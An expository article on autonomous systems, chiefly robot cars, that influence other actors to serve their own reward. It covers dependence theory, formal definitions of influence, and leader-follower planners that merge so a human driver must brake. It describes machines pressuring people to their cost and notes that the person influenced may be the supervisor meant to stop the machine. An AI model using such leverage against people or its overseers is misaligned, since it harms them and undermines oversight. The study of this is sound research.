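# Autonomous systems that influence other actors to meet their own goals

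## Machines whose goals depend on what others do

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its actions over time without a person directing each one. Autonomous cars, drones, robot arms and delivery robots work among people, and much of their work succeeds only if somebody else moves, waits, holds something steady or lets them pass. The machine can wait for this to happen, or it can use influence, which means changing another actor's behaviour in a way that serves its own goal.

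A robot car is on a slip road, and its lane ends in 200 metres. The gaps between the cars in the next lane are too short to enter, so it can join the traffic only if a human driver makes room.

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) considers several ways a robot car can merge into a human driver's lane, assuming the driver's goal is to keep her speed. A "selfish" robot car merges with a small gap, and she has to brake. A more courteous one leaves a larger gap so that she doesn't have to brake hard, and the most courteous leaves enough room that she doesn't slow at all. When both cars start slightly faster (0.9 metres per second instead of 0.85, still below walking pace), the selfish car accelerates and cuts in ahead of her, while a courteous one slows down and merges behind. The robot car gets into the lane in every case, but how much it inconveniences the driver varies.

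All this assumes that the other driver responds. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) includes tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the default controller runs the surrounding traffic. Those simulated vehicles do not interpret other drivers' intentions, so they are unlikely to yield, which would make the merge harder even for a human. Traffic in one example averaged 0.055 vehicles per metre, or about one every 18 metres. A robot car can only look for a gap in traffic like this, but among human drivers it can also try to get someone to yield.

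### Agents, policies and goals

An agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on what it senses. An embodied agent does so in physical space, through a body such as a car, a drone or a robot arm. "Actor" is a broader term for any person or machine whose own choices affect what happens, which includes a robot car and a human driver but not a crash barrier.

A policy is the rule by which an actor chooses its next action from what it has observed. A crude policy for the merge might be "steer left once the gap exceeds 12 metres, otherwise hold speed". Real policies are far more complicated, and engineers seldom write them by hand, instead specifying a reward, which is a number that the system's planning or training tries to make as large as possible. In the merging problem of *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019), one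 term of the reward favours a reasonable travel speed and another favours getting into the left lane, but neither refers to the other driver. A separate constraint requires the car to complete the merge before a marked section of road ends. The software plans the best sequence of moves a short way ahead, carries out the start of it and then plans again.

The reward represents the car's goal. Saying that a car has "its own goals" means only that engineers gave it an objective or trained it on one, and doesn't imply that the car is conscious. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi likewise warns in *Healing Social Sciences’ Psycho-phobia* (2015) that "mind" and "cognition" are not synonyms for consciousness.

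Castelfranchi's own test for a goal is stricter than everyday usage, though. *For a science of layered mechanisms* (2014) gives the example of a thermostat. Its set-point is a true goal because the device compares the room's temperature with it and acts on the difference. Saving fuel is only a "pseudo-goal" because, although engineers designed the heating system to save fuel, nothing inside it represents or pursues that aim. By this test, a car that calculates its reward while it plans has a goal in the full sense. It is less clear whether a car has one if its trained policy turns camera images straight into steering commands and never calculates a reward on the road. The looser usage covers both cars, which is useful because a driver who has to brake for one cannot tell which kind it is.

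### Needing what somebody else can do

In a conference talk, Castelfranchi (2011) treated autonomy as a relation in which X is autonomous from Y in a given context and for a given goal. A robot car may be autonomous from its passenger in steering but not from the driver in the next lane in merging. Castelfranchi, Cesta and Miceli (1993) had already argued in *Foundations for interaction* that a theory of how autonomous agents interact must start from a theory of how they depend on each other.

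Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022), in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, give an account that covers both people and machines, starting with interference. Because actors share a world, what one does can help another's goals (positive interference) or hamper them (negative interference). For example, a lorry that slows for a hill may open a gap that helps a robot car, and a van that closes the gap hampers it. Interference does not require a deliberate act. Barnes, Ekárt and Lewis (2019), in *Social Action in Socially Situated Agents*, point out that a second system can get in the way of the first just by being present in the same world.

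Dependence is more specific. Write $\tau$ for a task, meaning an action together with the goal it achieves, $c$ for the context and $t$ for the time. Agent $i$ then depends on agent $j$ when $i$ lacks the power to achieve the task and $j$ has it:

$$\text{ObjDep}(i,j,\tau,c,t) = \text{LoPow}(i,\tau,c,t) \wedge \text{Pow}(j,\tau,c,t)$$

Falcone and Castelfranchi call this objective dependence, because it holds whether or not either party knows about it. They measure each agent's ability as its probability of completing the task, from 0 to 1. An agent has the power to do the task if that probability is above a high threshold, and lacks it if the probability is below a low one. Between the two thresholds, it is uncertain whether the agent has the power. The robot car's dependence can therefore begin or end within seconds. If the traffic spreads out, the car's chance of merging unaided rises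 above the upper threshold and it no longer needs the driver.

However, an agent acts on what it believes. (A robot's "beliefs" are estimates held by its software.) Believed dependence consists of two beliefs, "I cannot do this" and "you can", and either may be wrong. A car whose sensors miss an open gap further back will pressure a driver unnecessarily. One that overestimates its own acceleration will ignore a driver whose help it needs, and reach the end of its lane before it can merge. The driver also has beliefs about the car's situation. If she has not noticed that its lane is ending, she has no reason to think it needs her help.

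Neither belief covers whether the other party *will* help. Falcone and Castelfranchi treat that as part of trust, which requires the helper to be willing as well as able. The driver on the motorway can ease off the accelerator, but she may not be willing to, and a merging car can affect her willingness far more than her ability.

### Shared goals, exchanges and one-sided need

Sometimes two agents depend on each other. Their dependence is mutual when they share a goal and each needs the other to reach it, as when a robot arm and a worker carry a sheet of glass together. If either lets go, the glass breaks. Their dependence is reciprocal when each needs the other for a different goal, so they may be able to exchange help. For example, on some stretches of motorway, joining cars must move left while leaving cars move right. A robot car joining there needs the driver on its left to open a gap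 so that it can stay on the motorway, and she needs the robot car to open one so that she can reach her exit.

The distinction matters because it predicts who will let the other down. Castelfranchi (1998), in *Through the Minds of the Agents*, argues that a rational agent in an exchange should try to cheat, taking the help and giving none back, whereas an agent with a shared goal would damage itself by damaging its partner. On the motorway, whoever crosses first has what it needed and gains nothing further by making room. The robot arm gets no such opportunity while the glass is in the air. (The prediction is most convincing between strangers. Two parties who expect to meet again have a reason to keep their side of the bargain.)

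In the merge from the slip road, the robot car depends on the driver in the full lane, but she needs nothing from it and does not share its goal of getting in, so the case fits neither pattern. She may let the car in out of kindness, as Castelfranchi allows that people adopt another's goal for its own sake. If she does not, the car has nothing to trade, but they do share the goal of avoiding a crash. By moving its nose over the line, the car makes braking the easiest way for her to avoid one. A machine with nothing to offer can therefore still achieve its goal, and its methods need the most scrutiny in cases like this.

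An agent's position also depends on how many others could help it and how many it needs. The robot car needs only one of the many drivers in the lane to cooperate, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call OR-dependence, and a refusal matters little as long as more drivers are coming. A car that must cross two full lanes needs a driver in each, which is AND-dependence, and one stubborn driver can stop it. An agent's position is also weaker when others want the same helper. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's measure of bargaining power, a potential partner with $p$ competing requests counts for only $1/(1+p)$ of what it otherwise would. If four warehouse robots call the same worker at once, and she relies on each of them for part of her own job, she counts for only a quarter as much to each robot.

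### Predicting a mind and trying to change it

An autonomous car whose goal depends on what a driver does has good reason to predict her behaviour. Castelfranchi (1997), in *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*, distinguishes "weak" social action, which rests on beliefs about another's mind, from "strong" social action, which rests on goals about another's mind and actions. The car's action is weak if it forecasts that the driver is about to slow for a lorry and merges in front of her when she does, and strong if it edges over the line *so that* she slows. The two merges might look much the same on film, which is part of Castelfranchi's point. *Modelling Agents Endowed with Social Practices* (2018) summarises his view as being that the mental states behind an action make it social, and that a description from outside cannot capture them.

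Machines blur the line between adapting to others and aiming to influence them. *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* describes a car that meets two simulated human drivers, one cautious and one aggressive. The car merges ahead of the cautious driver but behind the aggressive one, because it predicts that the aggressive driver will probably not yield. This looks like weak social action, since the car is adapting to what each driver is like, but it also merges ahead of the cautious driver partly because of her caution. Any planner that forecasts a driver's response to each of its possible moves and then picks the move with the highest reward will sometimes pick a move because it predicts that she will brake, even though her braking is not coded as a goal.

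Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2008), in *Cambiare la mente* ("Changing the mind"), hold that people interpret other minds mainly because they need to change them to suit their own agenda. According to Castelfranchi, changing what a thinking agent does requires changing its goals, which in turn requires changing its beliefs. When a merging car signals, the driver in the next lane forms a belief about what it is going to do. When its nose crosses the line, she forms a belief about what will happen if she holds her speed, and she gives up that goal. *Would you trust a vehicle merging into your lane?* (2023), which treats merging in congestion as a negotiation, suggests that a clear position along the lane could improve the chance of merging successfully.

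To decide whether a car influences the driver, it is therefore more useful to ask how the car's action changes her behaviour and whether that change increases the car's reward. Searching the software for a goal about her is a poor way to tell.

### What a body changes

Programs without bodies also depend on others and influence them. Perlo, Robey and Barez (2025), in *Embodied AI*, set embodied systems apart because they can learn from, reason about and act in the physical world. They sort the risks into physical, informational, economic and social, and judge that existing rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles do not cover them all. Among the physical risks, they single out harm from malicious use. The merging car can also do harm without malice, by taking a gap that is too small. Merging is already dangerous among human drivers. *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors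 at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* (2020) cites a count by the US road-safety regulator of nearly 30,000 highway merging collisions a year, a figure now at least six years old.

A robot can also make people depend on it just by taking up space. If a delivery robot stops in a narrow doorway, a resident cannot leave until it moves. A program without a body would first have to get hold of something valuable, such as a password or a file, to create this kind of dependence. Falcone and Castelfranchi list depriving another agent of a resource or skill as one way to make it dependent, along with leading it to believe that it lacks one. Their list also includes subtler methods, such as prompting a new goal that the other agent cannot reach alone, or making rival helpers look less able.

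Someone who opens a chatbot has at least chosen to deal with it, whereas the driver in the full lane bought no product and accepted no terms. She may not even know that the car beside her has no human driver, and she cannot opt out without leaving the road.

Physical acts are also hard to reverse. An office program that overwrites a document can often restore the old version, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs five seconds and 75 metres to stop. Its choices therefore limit what it and everyone near it can do well before any collision. If the driver brakes too late, or the car behind her does, correcting the policy afterwards can't undo the collision.

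The scene on the slip road raises most of the important questions about these machines. They include where influence ends and mere side effects begin, and how a car can predict, in a fraction of a second, what a stranger will do if it moves left. Drivers who meet such cars every day will learn from them and may stop giving way, and some of the other vehicles will themselves be machines that learn. A robot could also ask for the gap, or pay for it. It is less obvious why a system would start influencing others when nobody told it to, or when influence becomes manipulation, which is wrongful because of how it works or whom it serves. The person whose behaviour determines whether a machine gets its reward may also be the supervisor whose job is to stop it, so it is urgent to know what limits on influence designers can build and whether those limits hold.

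## What counts as influence

People respond to a robot car in many ways, such as looking at its sensors, leaving a longer gap or braking when it edges over the line. Only some of these responses help the car. Roboticists and logicians have both proposed exact definitions of influence, which differ on whether the influencer has to gain anything and how reliably the other party has to respond.

### A higher reward and a changed person

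Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, compare two versions of a robot. It begins with a policy $\pi_R^0$, and the person near it has a baseline policy $\pi_H^0$. A new robot policy $\pi_R'$ is influential if

$$\mathbb{E}[R_R \mid \pi_R'] > \mathbb{E}[R_R \mid \pi_R^0] \quad \text{and} \quad \pi_H' \neq \pi_H^0$$

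Here $R_R$ is the robot's total reward over the interaction, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes, and $\pi_H'$ is the policy the person follows when the robot uses its new policy. In the paper's example, a robot car's goal is to keep a human driver at a safe speed. At first it plans to stay in the right lane while she speeds along the left. Under the new policy it merges in front of her, she switches from aggressive to defensive driving, and its reward rises.

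The definition covers only interdependent settings, in which each party's reward depends on what both of them do. This is a weaker requirement than dependence in Falcone and Castelfranchi's sense, since a shared risk of crashing is enough to meet it.

Whether an action counts as influence depends largely on the baseline it is compared with, which Sagheb and colleagues leave open. Suppose a merging car earns 4 points by waiting for a gap, 8 by edging over the line so that a driver in the next lane brakes, and 9 by cutting straight in, which also makes her brake. Edging over is influential compared with waiting but not compared with cutting in, even though the car makes her brake whichever baseline is used. Waiting is the more informative baseline because a car that waits is not yet benefiting from her reaction.

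The word "policy" also causes a problem. In the formal definition, the person's policy maps everything she has observed, including the robot's earlier moves, to her next action. A driver who always brakes when somebody cuts in is following the same policy when she brakes for a robot car, so on a strict reading the standard example of influence doesn't meet the definition. Sagheb and colleagues also describe influence informally as a shift in the person's *behaviour*, which avoids the problem. A change of policy, by contrast, carries over to the next encounter, as when drivers in their experiments stopped yielding to a car that had repeatedly pushed in.

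The formal definition also doesn't require its two conditions to be connected. Suppose a company updates its delivery robots to take a shorter route and flash their lights at crossings. Deliveries speed up because of the route, and pedestrians look up because of the lights. The robots count as influential because reward has risen and people behave differently, even though reward would have risen just as much if nobody had looked up. The informal description would exclude this case, because it requires the change in the person to help the robot.

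### A robotaxi that gained nothing

The missing link matters in real traffic. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that in October 2025 a routing error sent a driverless Waymo taxi onto US 101 just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. The car was not qualified for freeways, so it stopped in the right lane, where there was no shoulder.

According to Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, two buses and two cars then came off the ramp and passed the robotaxi on its left. After the robotaxi had stood there for two minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV also moved left and struck a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup lost control, went through the barrier and fell to the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain. Nothing had touched the robotaxi, which later drove on by itself.

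The robotaxi caused at least five drivers to swerve. Their swerving was a side effect, meaning a change in another actor's behaviour that does not serve the goal of the system that caused it. Waymo's cars had similar side effects that December, when a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights. Fortune (2025) reported that some of the cars stopped in the middle of intersections and forced other cars to swerve around them.

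Sagheb and colleagues' formal conditions do not settle whether the robotaxi in the freeway case was influential, because the answer depends on its reward. If the reward measured only progress towards the passenger's destination, stopping earned less than driving on, and the car was not influential. If the software also heavily penalised unauthorised freeway driving, stopping earned more and both conditions held, although the swerving contributed nothing to the gain.

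A good test is to imagine the other drivers making the same change unprompted, and to check whether the machine would have been better off. If the driver beside the slip road had slowed for reasons of her own, the merging car could have moved in, so her slowing serves its goal. The robotaxi on US 101 would still have been stuck if the drivers had kept left for reasons of their own, so their swerving did not serve its goal. Swerving did keep them from hitting the car, but if that were enough, every parked lorry would count as influencing everyone who steers round it.

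### Tracing a gain through somebody else's response

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, formalize nearly the same test. In their main example, an AI system suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override it. If a different suggestion would have led to a better outcome, the reason may be that the suggested treatment was better or that the suggestion would have prompted the clinician to override it.

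To separate the two, they compare imagined worlds. For the merge, one is a world where the car edges over and the driver brakes, and another is a world where it waits and she holds her speed. The third is a mixture in which the car waits but she brakes anyway, exactly as she would have if it had edged over. The effect that passes through the driver is then

$$P(\text{merged} \mid \text{car waits, she brakes}) - P(\text{merged} \mid \text{car waits, she drives on})$$

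Taken literally, this gives the wrong answer here. In the mixed world, the car's later moves also stay as they were when it waited, so it drives past the gap she has opened and the effect is zero. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) gives a version that suits the merge better. It takes everyone's later actions, including the car's, from the world where the car edged over, so the car moves into the gap and the effect includes the resulting gain.

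The Shapley value then divides the gain among the agents by averaging what each one adds across every order in which they could be added. If the other driver brakes but the car doesn't move left, the car doesn't get into the lane. If the car moves left but she doesn't brake, they crash. A safe merge requires both actions, so each agent receives half the credit.

In one simulated sepsis case, the treatment failed, but it would have had an 82% chance of succeeding if the clinician had overridden the AI system at the tenth step. About 46% of that effect would have come through later actions by the clinician and the AI system, and the other 54% through changes in the patient's condition. Calculating these figures requires a causal model of how each party would have acted. Several models can fit the same records but give different results for what would have happened, so the method adds an assumption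 about how chance enters the model. That assumption would be hard to check when the people being modelled are strangers on a road.

### Leaving the other party a choice

An agent can cause an effect through another person without giving her any say in it. *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence* (Lorini and Sartor, 2014) defines influence with this problem in mind. It uses STIT ("seeing to it that") logic, which describes what an agent's choice guarantees. Under its definition, agent $i$ influences agent $j$ to perform an action if $i$ sees to it that every rational choice of $j$ leads to that action, where a choice is rational if it fits $j$'s own preferences.

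In their example, an apple, a banana and a pear are on a table. Agent $j$ prefers the apple to the banana and the banana to the pear, and $i$ chooses first. If $i$ eats the apple, $j$ can still take either remaining fruit, but only the banana is a rational choice. So by eating the apple, $i$ influences $j$ to eat the banana. If $i$ had eaten the banana or the pear, $j$ would have taken the apple.

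In symbols, with $\varphi$ for the result of $j$'s action, the definition is

$$[i\ \text{infl}\ j]\,\varphi \;=\; [i\ \text{stit}]\; X\; [j\ \text{rdstit}]\,\varphi$$

The first operator means that $i$'s present choice guarantees that the rest of the formula is true, and $X$ means "at the next moment". The last operator means that if $j$ then chooses rationally, $j$'s choice makes $\varphi$ true and $\varphi$ could have been false.

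That final clause separates influence from force. Lorini and Sartor prove that $i$ can never simply guarantee that $j$ will deliberately bring something about. A guarantee would leave $j$ no alternative, and a result that nobody could have avoided is not $j$'s doing. If $i$ pushed the banana down $j$'s throat, $j$ would eat it without acting.

A robot car that pushes another car sideways uses force. One that edges over the lane line influences the other driver, because she can still choose to hold her speed and crash, though braking is her only sensible choice. The victim of an armed robber has a similarly limited choice, and Lorini and Sartor count threats as influence, along with bribes and rewards. A single act may also combine force and influence. A delivery robot that blocks a doorway physically stops the resident from leaving, but she can still choose whether to wait or ask it to move.

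In this sense, a system influences another actor by removing some of that actor's options, adding new ones or changing what they are worth. Eating the apple removes the other actor's option to eat it. A robot car that drops back to open a gap gives the driver alongside the option of moving into it, and one that edges over the lane line changes how worthwhile it is for that driver to hold her speed.

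A weakness of the basic definition is that it can count $i$ as influencing $j$ even when $j$ would act the same way whatever $i$ did. For example, if $i$ can take only the apple or the pear and $j$ likes bananas best, $j$ will eat the banana either way, yet $i$ still counts as influencing $j$ to eat it. Lorini and Sartor therefore add "strong influence", which requires that $j$'s action depend on $i$'s choice.

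Neither version requires $i$ to gain. Agent $i$ may have eaten the apple out of hunger, without caring what happened to the banana. The stalled robotaxi influenced the drivers who passed it if going round it was their only rational response, and Lorini and Sartor explicitly include unintended obstruction. Their definition is much less restrictive than Sagheb and colleagues' about whose interests the change serves.

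### People who respond only sometimes

The definition is also much stricter about the response. Some drivers yield to a merging car and others, just as rationally, speed up to pass it. If both choices fit a driver's preferences, the car does not influence her to yield, even if she usually does. Irrational people raise a different difficulty, because the formula covers only what $j$ does *if* $j$ chooses rationally. "$i$ influences $j$ to eat the banana" therefore remains true even when $j$ irrationally eats the pear.

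Averaging over many encounters handles both better. Suppose a car earns 10 points for entering the lane at once and 4 for waiting, and loses nothing by falling back to waiting if the driver refuses. If she yields with probability $p$, the car's expected reward is $4 + 6p$ points. If edging over raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.3, the expected reward rises from 4.6 to 5.8, so the car has gained through her behaviour even though she still refuses most of the time. The gain is the same whether drivers yield after sensible reflection or in a panic.

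Robotics researchers have several ways to measure such shifts in probability. Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, trained a model to forecast car B's path both with and without knowledge of car A's planned path. They trained it on the equivalent of 18 years of continuous driving, and knowing A's path cut the error in forecasting B's by about 10%. They define A's degree of influence on B as the distance between the two forecasts:

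$$D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(S^B \mid s^A)\;\|\;p(S^B)\,\right]$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the forecasts agree and grows as they differ more. Suppose that, without knowing A's plan, the model gives B an 80% chance of holding its speed and a 20% chance of slowing. Given that A will change lanes, the chances become 10% and 90%. The divergence is $0.1 \ln(0.1/0.8) + 0.9 \ln(0.9/0.2)$, or about 1.15.

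Real paths have far more detail than a choice between two options, and their divergences are higher. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which presents a Waymo dataset, applies the measure to pairs of road users. It reports divergences above 10 for 73% of pairs in scenes chosen for interaction and for 48% in the standard set. High scores are therefore common even in scenes that were not chosen for interaction.

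The divergence measures something closer to surprise than to influence. If a car cuts in so predictably that the first forecast already allows for it, the two forecasts barely differ and the score is near zero, however hard the driver behind has to brake. Averaging the score over all of A's possible paths gives the same value from A to B as from B to A, so the average cannot show which of them influenced the other.

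Learning what car A will do can also change the forecast for car B when neither car affects the other. When an ambulance approaches, both may slow for the siren, so learning that A will slow raises the predicted chance that B will. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) warns more generally that a forecast conditioned on an action does not by itself show how others would have responded to an action the robot never took.

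Another approach is to forecast what the person would have done without the robot. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) describes a robot car that scores each nearby driver by how much the driver's forecast path differs with and without the car present. The car then uses the score to judge whom it can negotiate with and when to go, so the measure also helps it influence drivers. Unlike the averaged divergence, this comparison has a direction. But it counts everything the robot's presence causes as influence, so the stalled robotaxi would score highly.

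Comparing rewards instead of paths would take the goal into account again. *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025) objects that this requires knowing each party's task, which may be hard to infer. The objection is weaker when the question is only whether a robot gained, because its engineers know what they rewarded.

### Designers, messages and power

Sometimes someone other than the machine benefits. A city might run robot buses at 30 kilometres per hour so that the drivers behind them slow down too, while the buses' reward depends only on their own timetable and speed. The slower traffic serves the city's goal but not the buses', and resembles the fuel saving that Castelfranchi called a pseudo-goal of a heating system. In this case the city is influencing the drivers, using the buses as its instrument.

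A robot's appearance can work in a similar way. Sagheb and colleagues study influence by action, which they distinguish from influence by design, where features such as posture or apparent gender affect people's willingness to cooperate. If a friendly face gets a delivery robot more help at doors, the robot's reward rises. But the designer chose the face, and it is the same under the old and new policies, so comparing the policies will miss its effect.

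Whether an action counts as influence depends on whether it changes another actor's behaviour and whom the change serves. Influence overlaps with communication, but a car's indicator may inform a driver without changing what she does, and a car that creeps forward can make her brake without a light or sound signal.

An agent can have power without ever using it. Lorini, Troquard and colleagues, in *Grounding Power on Actions and Mental Attitudes*, hold that an agent has the power to achieve something only if a particular action would achieve it and the agent correctly believes that this action would do so. Someone who knows that a treasure is behind one of two doors, but not which one, can open either door but lacks the power to get the treasure. On this account, the power to influence is the power to make another agent intend to take or refrain from an action.

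In Lorini and Troquard's sense, a robot car with an accurate model of how drivers respond has the power to influence them even when it makes nobody brake. A robot car can also influence drivers without having this power. For example, drivers may wave it through because it hesitates, although nothing in its software links hesitation to their response.

### A working definition

From here on, a change in another actor's behaviour counts as influence only if the influencer does better than if it had not sought the change, and at least part of that gain comes from what the other actor does differently. The other actor must still be acting, so physically pushing or dragging it does not count. A single act, such as braking, or a greater likelihood of that act is enough, even without a lasting change of policy.

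This definition does not require influence to be intentional. Sagheb and colleagues call influence "intentional change", but their formal conditions do not include intention. The definition does not require awareness either, so a driver may not notice that a car is affecting her, and the car's software may contain no representation of her. Covert and open influence both fit the definition, although the difference matters a great deal in deciding whether influence is manipulation.

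Influence in this sense is also not necessarily harmful. The robot car that merges in front of a speeding driver to slow her down influences her, perhaps to her benefit. The robotaxi on US 101 contributed to a crash that sent a truck off a bridge, but it did not influence anyone in this sense.

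## How a robot plans around another person's reaction

To influence a driver deliberately, a robot car needs a human model, which predicts how the driver will respond to each action the car might take. Conventional planners don't use one. They forecast where nearby cars are going, treat the forecasts as fixed and keep out of the way. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues argued that this approach ignores how other drivers react to the car and makes robot cars defensive and hard to interpret. They introduced a planner that accounts for those reactions when choosing what the car does, and later researchers have built on it.

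Before the car goes on the road, engineers use driving data to learn what drivers want. On the road, the software starts with a short plan for the car, predicts the other driver's best response, scores the outcome for the car and adjusts the plan until the score stops rising. The car then carries out the first step, observes what happened and plans again.

### Learning what drivers want

In this method, the human model treats the driver as someone who is also maximising a reward. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, her doctoral thesis, sets out the mathematics in full. The driver's reward at each moment is

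$$r_H(x, u_R, u_H) = w \cdot \phi(x, u_R, u_H)$$

where $x$ is the state of the road (the position, heading and speed of each car), $u_R$ is what the robot car does and $u_H$ is what the human driver does, each a combination of steering and acceleration. Engineers write the list of features $\phi$ by hand. It can include the distances to lane boundaries and other cars, as Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, explains. The weights $w$ represent how much the driver cares about each feature.

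Nobody can observe the weights, so Sadigh estimated them by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour the reward that would explain it. People drove in a simulator, and the algorithm searched for weights under which their driving would score well. For example, if a driver slows down whenever the gap ahead shrinks, the weight on keeping a gap must be large compared with the weight on speed. People don't drive perfectly, so the algorithm requires only that each demonstration score better than small variations on it.

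This produces one set of weights for everybody, so the model makes the same forecast for a cautious driver as for an aggressive one. Wilko Schwarting and colleagues instead estimate how selfish or altruistic each driver is. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, this cut their prediction error by 25% in a test on 92 merges by human drivers. They also found that merging drivers are more competitive than the drivers around them.

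### Putting the response inside the plan

The robot car and the driver each affect the other, and neither knows exactly what the other wants. A full treatment would model this as a game and look for an equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither party could do better by changing only its own. Sadigh rejects this approach because it requires far too much computation, people don't solve games while driving, and a game can have several equilibria with no obvious way to choose among them.

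She replaces it with a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first, knowing that the other will respond as best it can. The robot car leads and the driver follows. Over the next $N$ time steps, the driver's total reward $R_H$ is the sum of her rewards $r_H$ at each step. Her predicted response to a plan $u_R$ is

$$u_H^*(x, u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x, u_R, u_H)$$

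and the robot car chooses

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x, u_R, u_H^*(x, u_R)\big)$$

Here $u_R$ and $u_H$ are sequences of actions, $R_R$ is the robot car's total reward over the same period, and "arg max" means the choice that makes the expression after it as large as possible. A star marks the chosen sequence. The optimisation is nested because the software must solve the first equation to calculate any plan's reward in the second.

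Trying every plan would take too long, so the software improves one plan gradually, using the slope of the reward:

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R}$$

The last term is the direct effect of changing the plan, such as getting closer to the destination. The product before it is the indirect effect through the driver, calculated by multiplying how much her actions affect the robot car's objective by how much a change in the plan changes her actions. A planner that treats her as a moving obstacle sets that product to zero.

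The difficult part is $\partial u_H^*/\partial u_R$, because $u_H^*$ is itself the result of an optimisation. Sadigh uses the fact that the slope of the driver's reward is zero at her best response. Differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = \left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1}\left[-\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}\right]$$

Suppose the driver wants to travel at 30 metres per second, but the speed that feels safe to her falls by 1 metre per second for each unit the robot car moves towards her lane. If $u_H$ is her speed and $u_R$ is how far the robot car moves, her reward might be $-(u_H-30)^2-(u_H-(30-u_R))^2$. The second derivative with respect to $u_H$ is $-4$ and the mixed derivative is $-2$, so the formula gives $2/(-4)$, or $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. She slows by half a metre per second for each unit the robot car moves over,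 and the planner can calculate this without testing any plan on her.

The search finds a plan that is better than similar plans but may not be the best overall. It also assumes that the driver knows what the robot car is about to do. Sadigh justifies this assumption by keeping the planning horizon short enough for a person to extrapolate the car's movement, and constant replanning limits how long an error can persist. She accepts that the model would fail with a driver who actively worked against the car.

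### Ten drivers in a simulator

Sadigh tested the planner on ten licensed drivers with at least two years' experience, who used a steering wheel and pedals to control a car in a two-dimensional simulation. In the control condition, the robot car's reward favoured speed and avoiding collisions. The experimental condition added a term that rewarded the robot when the driver behaved in a particular way. When the goal was to slow the driver down, for example, this term was minus the square of her speed.

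The robot car slowed drivers by merging in front of them. Their squared speed was significantly lower than in the control condition ($F(1,160)=228.54$, $p<0.0001$). The $F$ statistic compares the difference between conditions with the variation within them, and it would usually be near 1 if only chance were at work.

In another scenario, the robot car had to make the driver behind it move left or right. It straddled two lanes, and drivers went round it on the side that the robot's reward favoured ($F(2,227)=55.58$, $p<0.0001$). At an intersection, significantly more drivers crossed first when the reward encouraged it ($\chi^2(1,129)=106.41$, $p<0.0001$). Real drivers responded in the intended direction but did not match the simulated driver, which followed the model exactly. These statistics come from repeated measurements of only ten people, so they are much better evidence that the effect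 exists than that it holds across all kinds of drivers.

At an intersection, a robot car backed up slightly to get a human driver to go first. Nobody had programmed it to reverse or told it that reversing is a signal. Its planner found that if the car backed up, the driver's predicted best response was to go. A human driver might interpret the movement as "after you", but the software contains no model of communication.

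In all three tests, however, engineers had explicitly rewarded the effect on the driver, and the planner worked out how to achieve it. Sadigh and colleagues found that even without such a reward, the car would merge in front of a human driver to reach its own goal faster, because the slope of its reward included the benefit of her braking. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) reports that a robot car planning this way is more efficient than one that treats the person as a moving obstacle.

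### A merge with payoffs

A small example shows how the calculation leads to a merge. Each cell below lists the robot car's payoff first, then the driver's.

| | Driver brakes | Driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot car merges** | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |
| **Robot car waits** | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |

If the robot car merges, the driver can brake and lose 1 or hold her speed and lose 100, so she brakes and the robot car gets 5. If it waits, she gets 2 by holding her speed and 0 by braking, so she holds her speed and the robot car gets 0. The robot car therefore merges. The driver ends up with −1 instead of the 2 she would have got if it had waited, even though she responded as well as she could.

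The result depends on who leads. Suppose the driver could commit first, perhaps by closing the gap and staring straight ahead. If she commits to holding her speed, the robot car's best response is to wait, and she gets 2. If she commits to braking, the robot car merges, and she gets −1. She would therefore hold her speed, and the robot car would stay in its lane. "Merge and brake" and "wait and hold speed" are both equilibria of this game, and the leader-follower assumption selects the one that is better for the robot car. However, the driver may not accept the role of follower.

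She might also be looking at her phone. Suppose that after a merge she holds her speed with probability $p$. The robot car's expected payoff from merging is then

$$5(1-p) - 100p = 5 - 105p$$

Waiting still has an expected reward of 0, so merging is better only if $p$ is below $5/105$, or about 4.8%. If the model puts $p$ at 1%, the robot car calculates an expected reward of 3.95 for merging, and it merges. If the true probability on that road is 10%, the expected reward is actually −5.5 and the car should have waited. The reward and the planning algorithm are the same in both cases, so the car makes a dangerous choice only because its human model is wrong.

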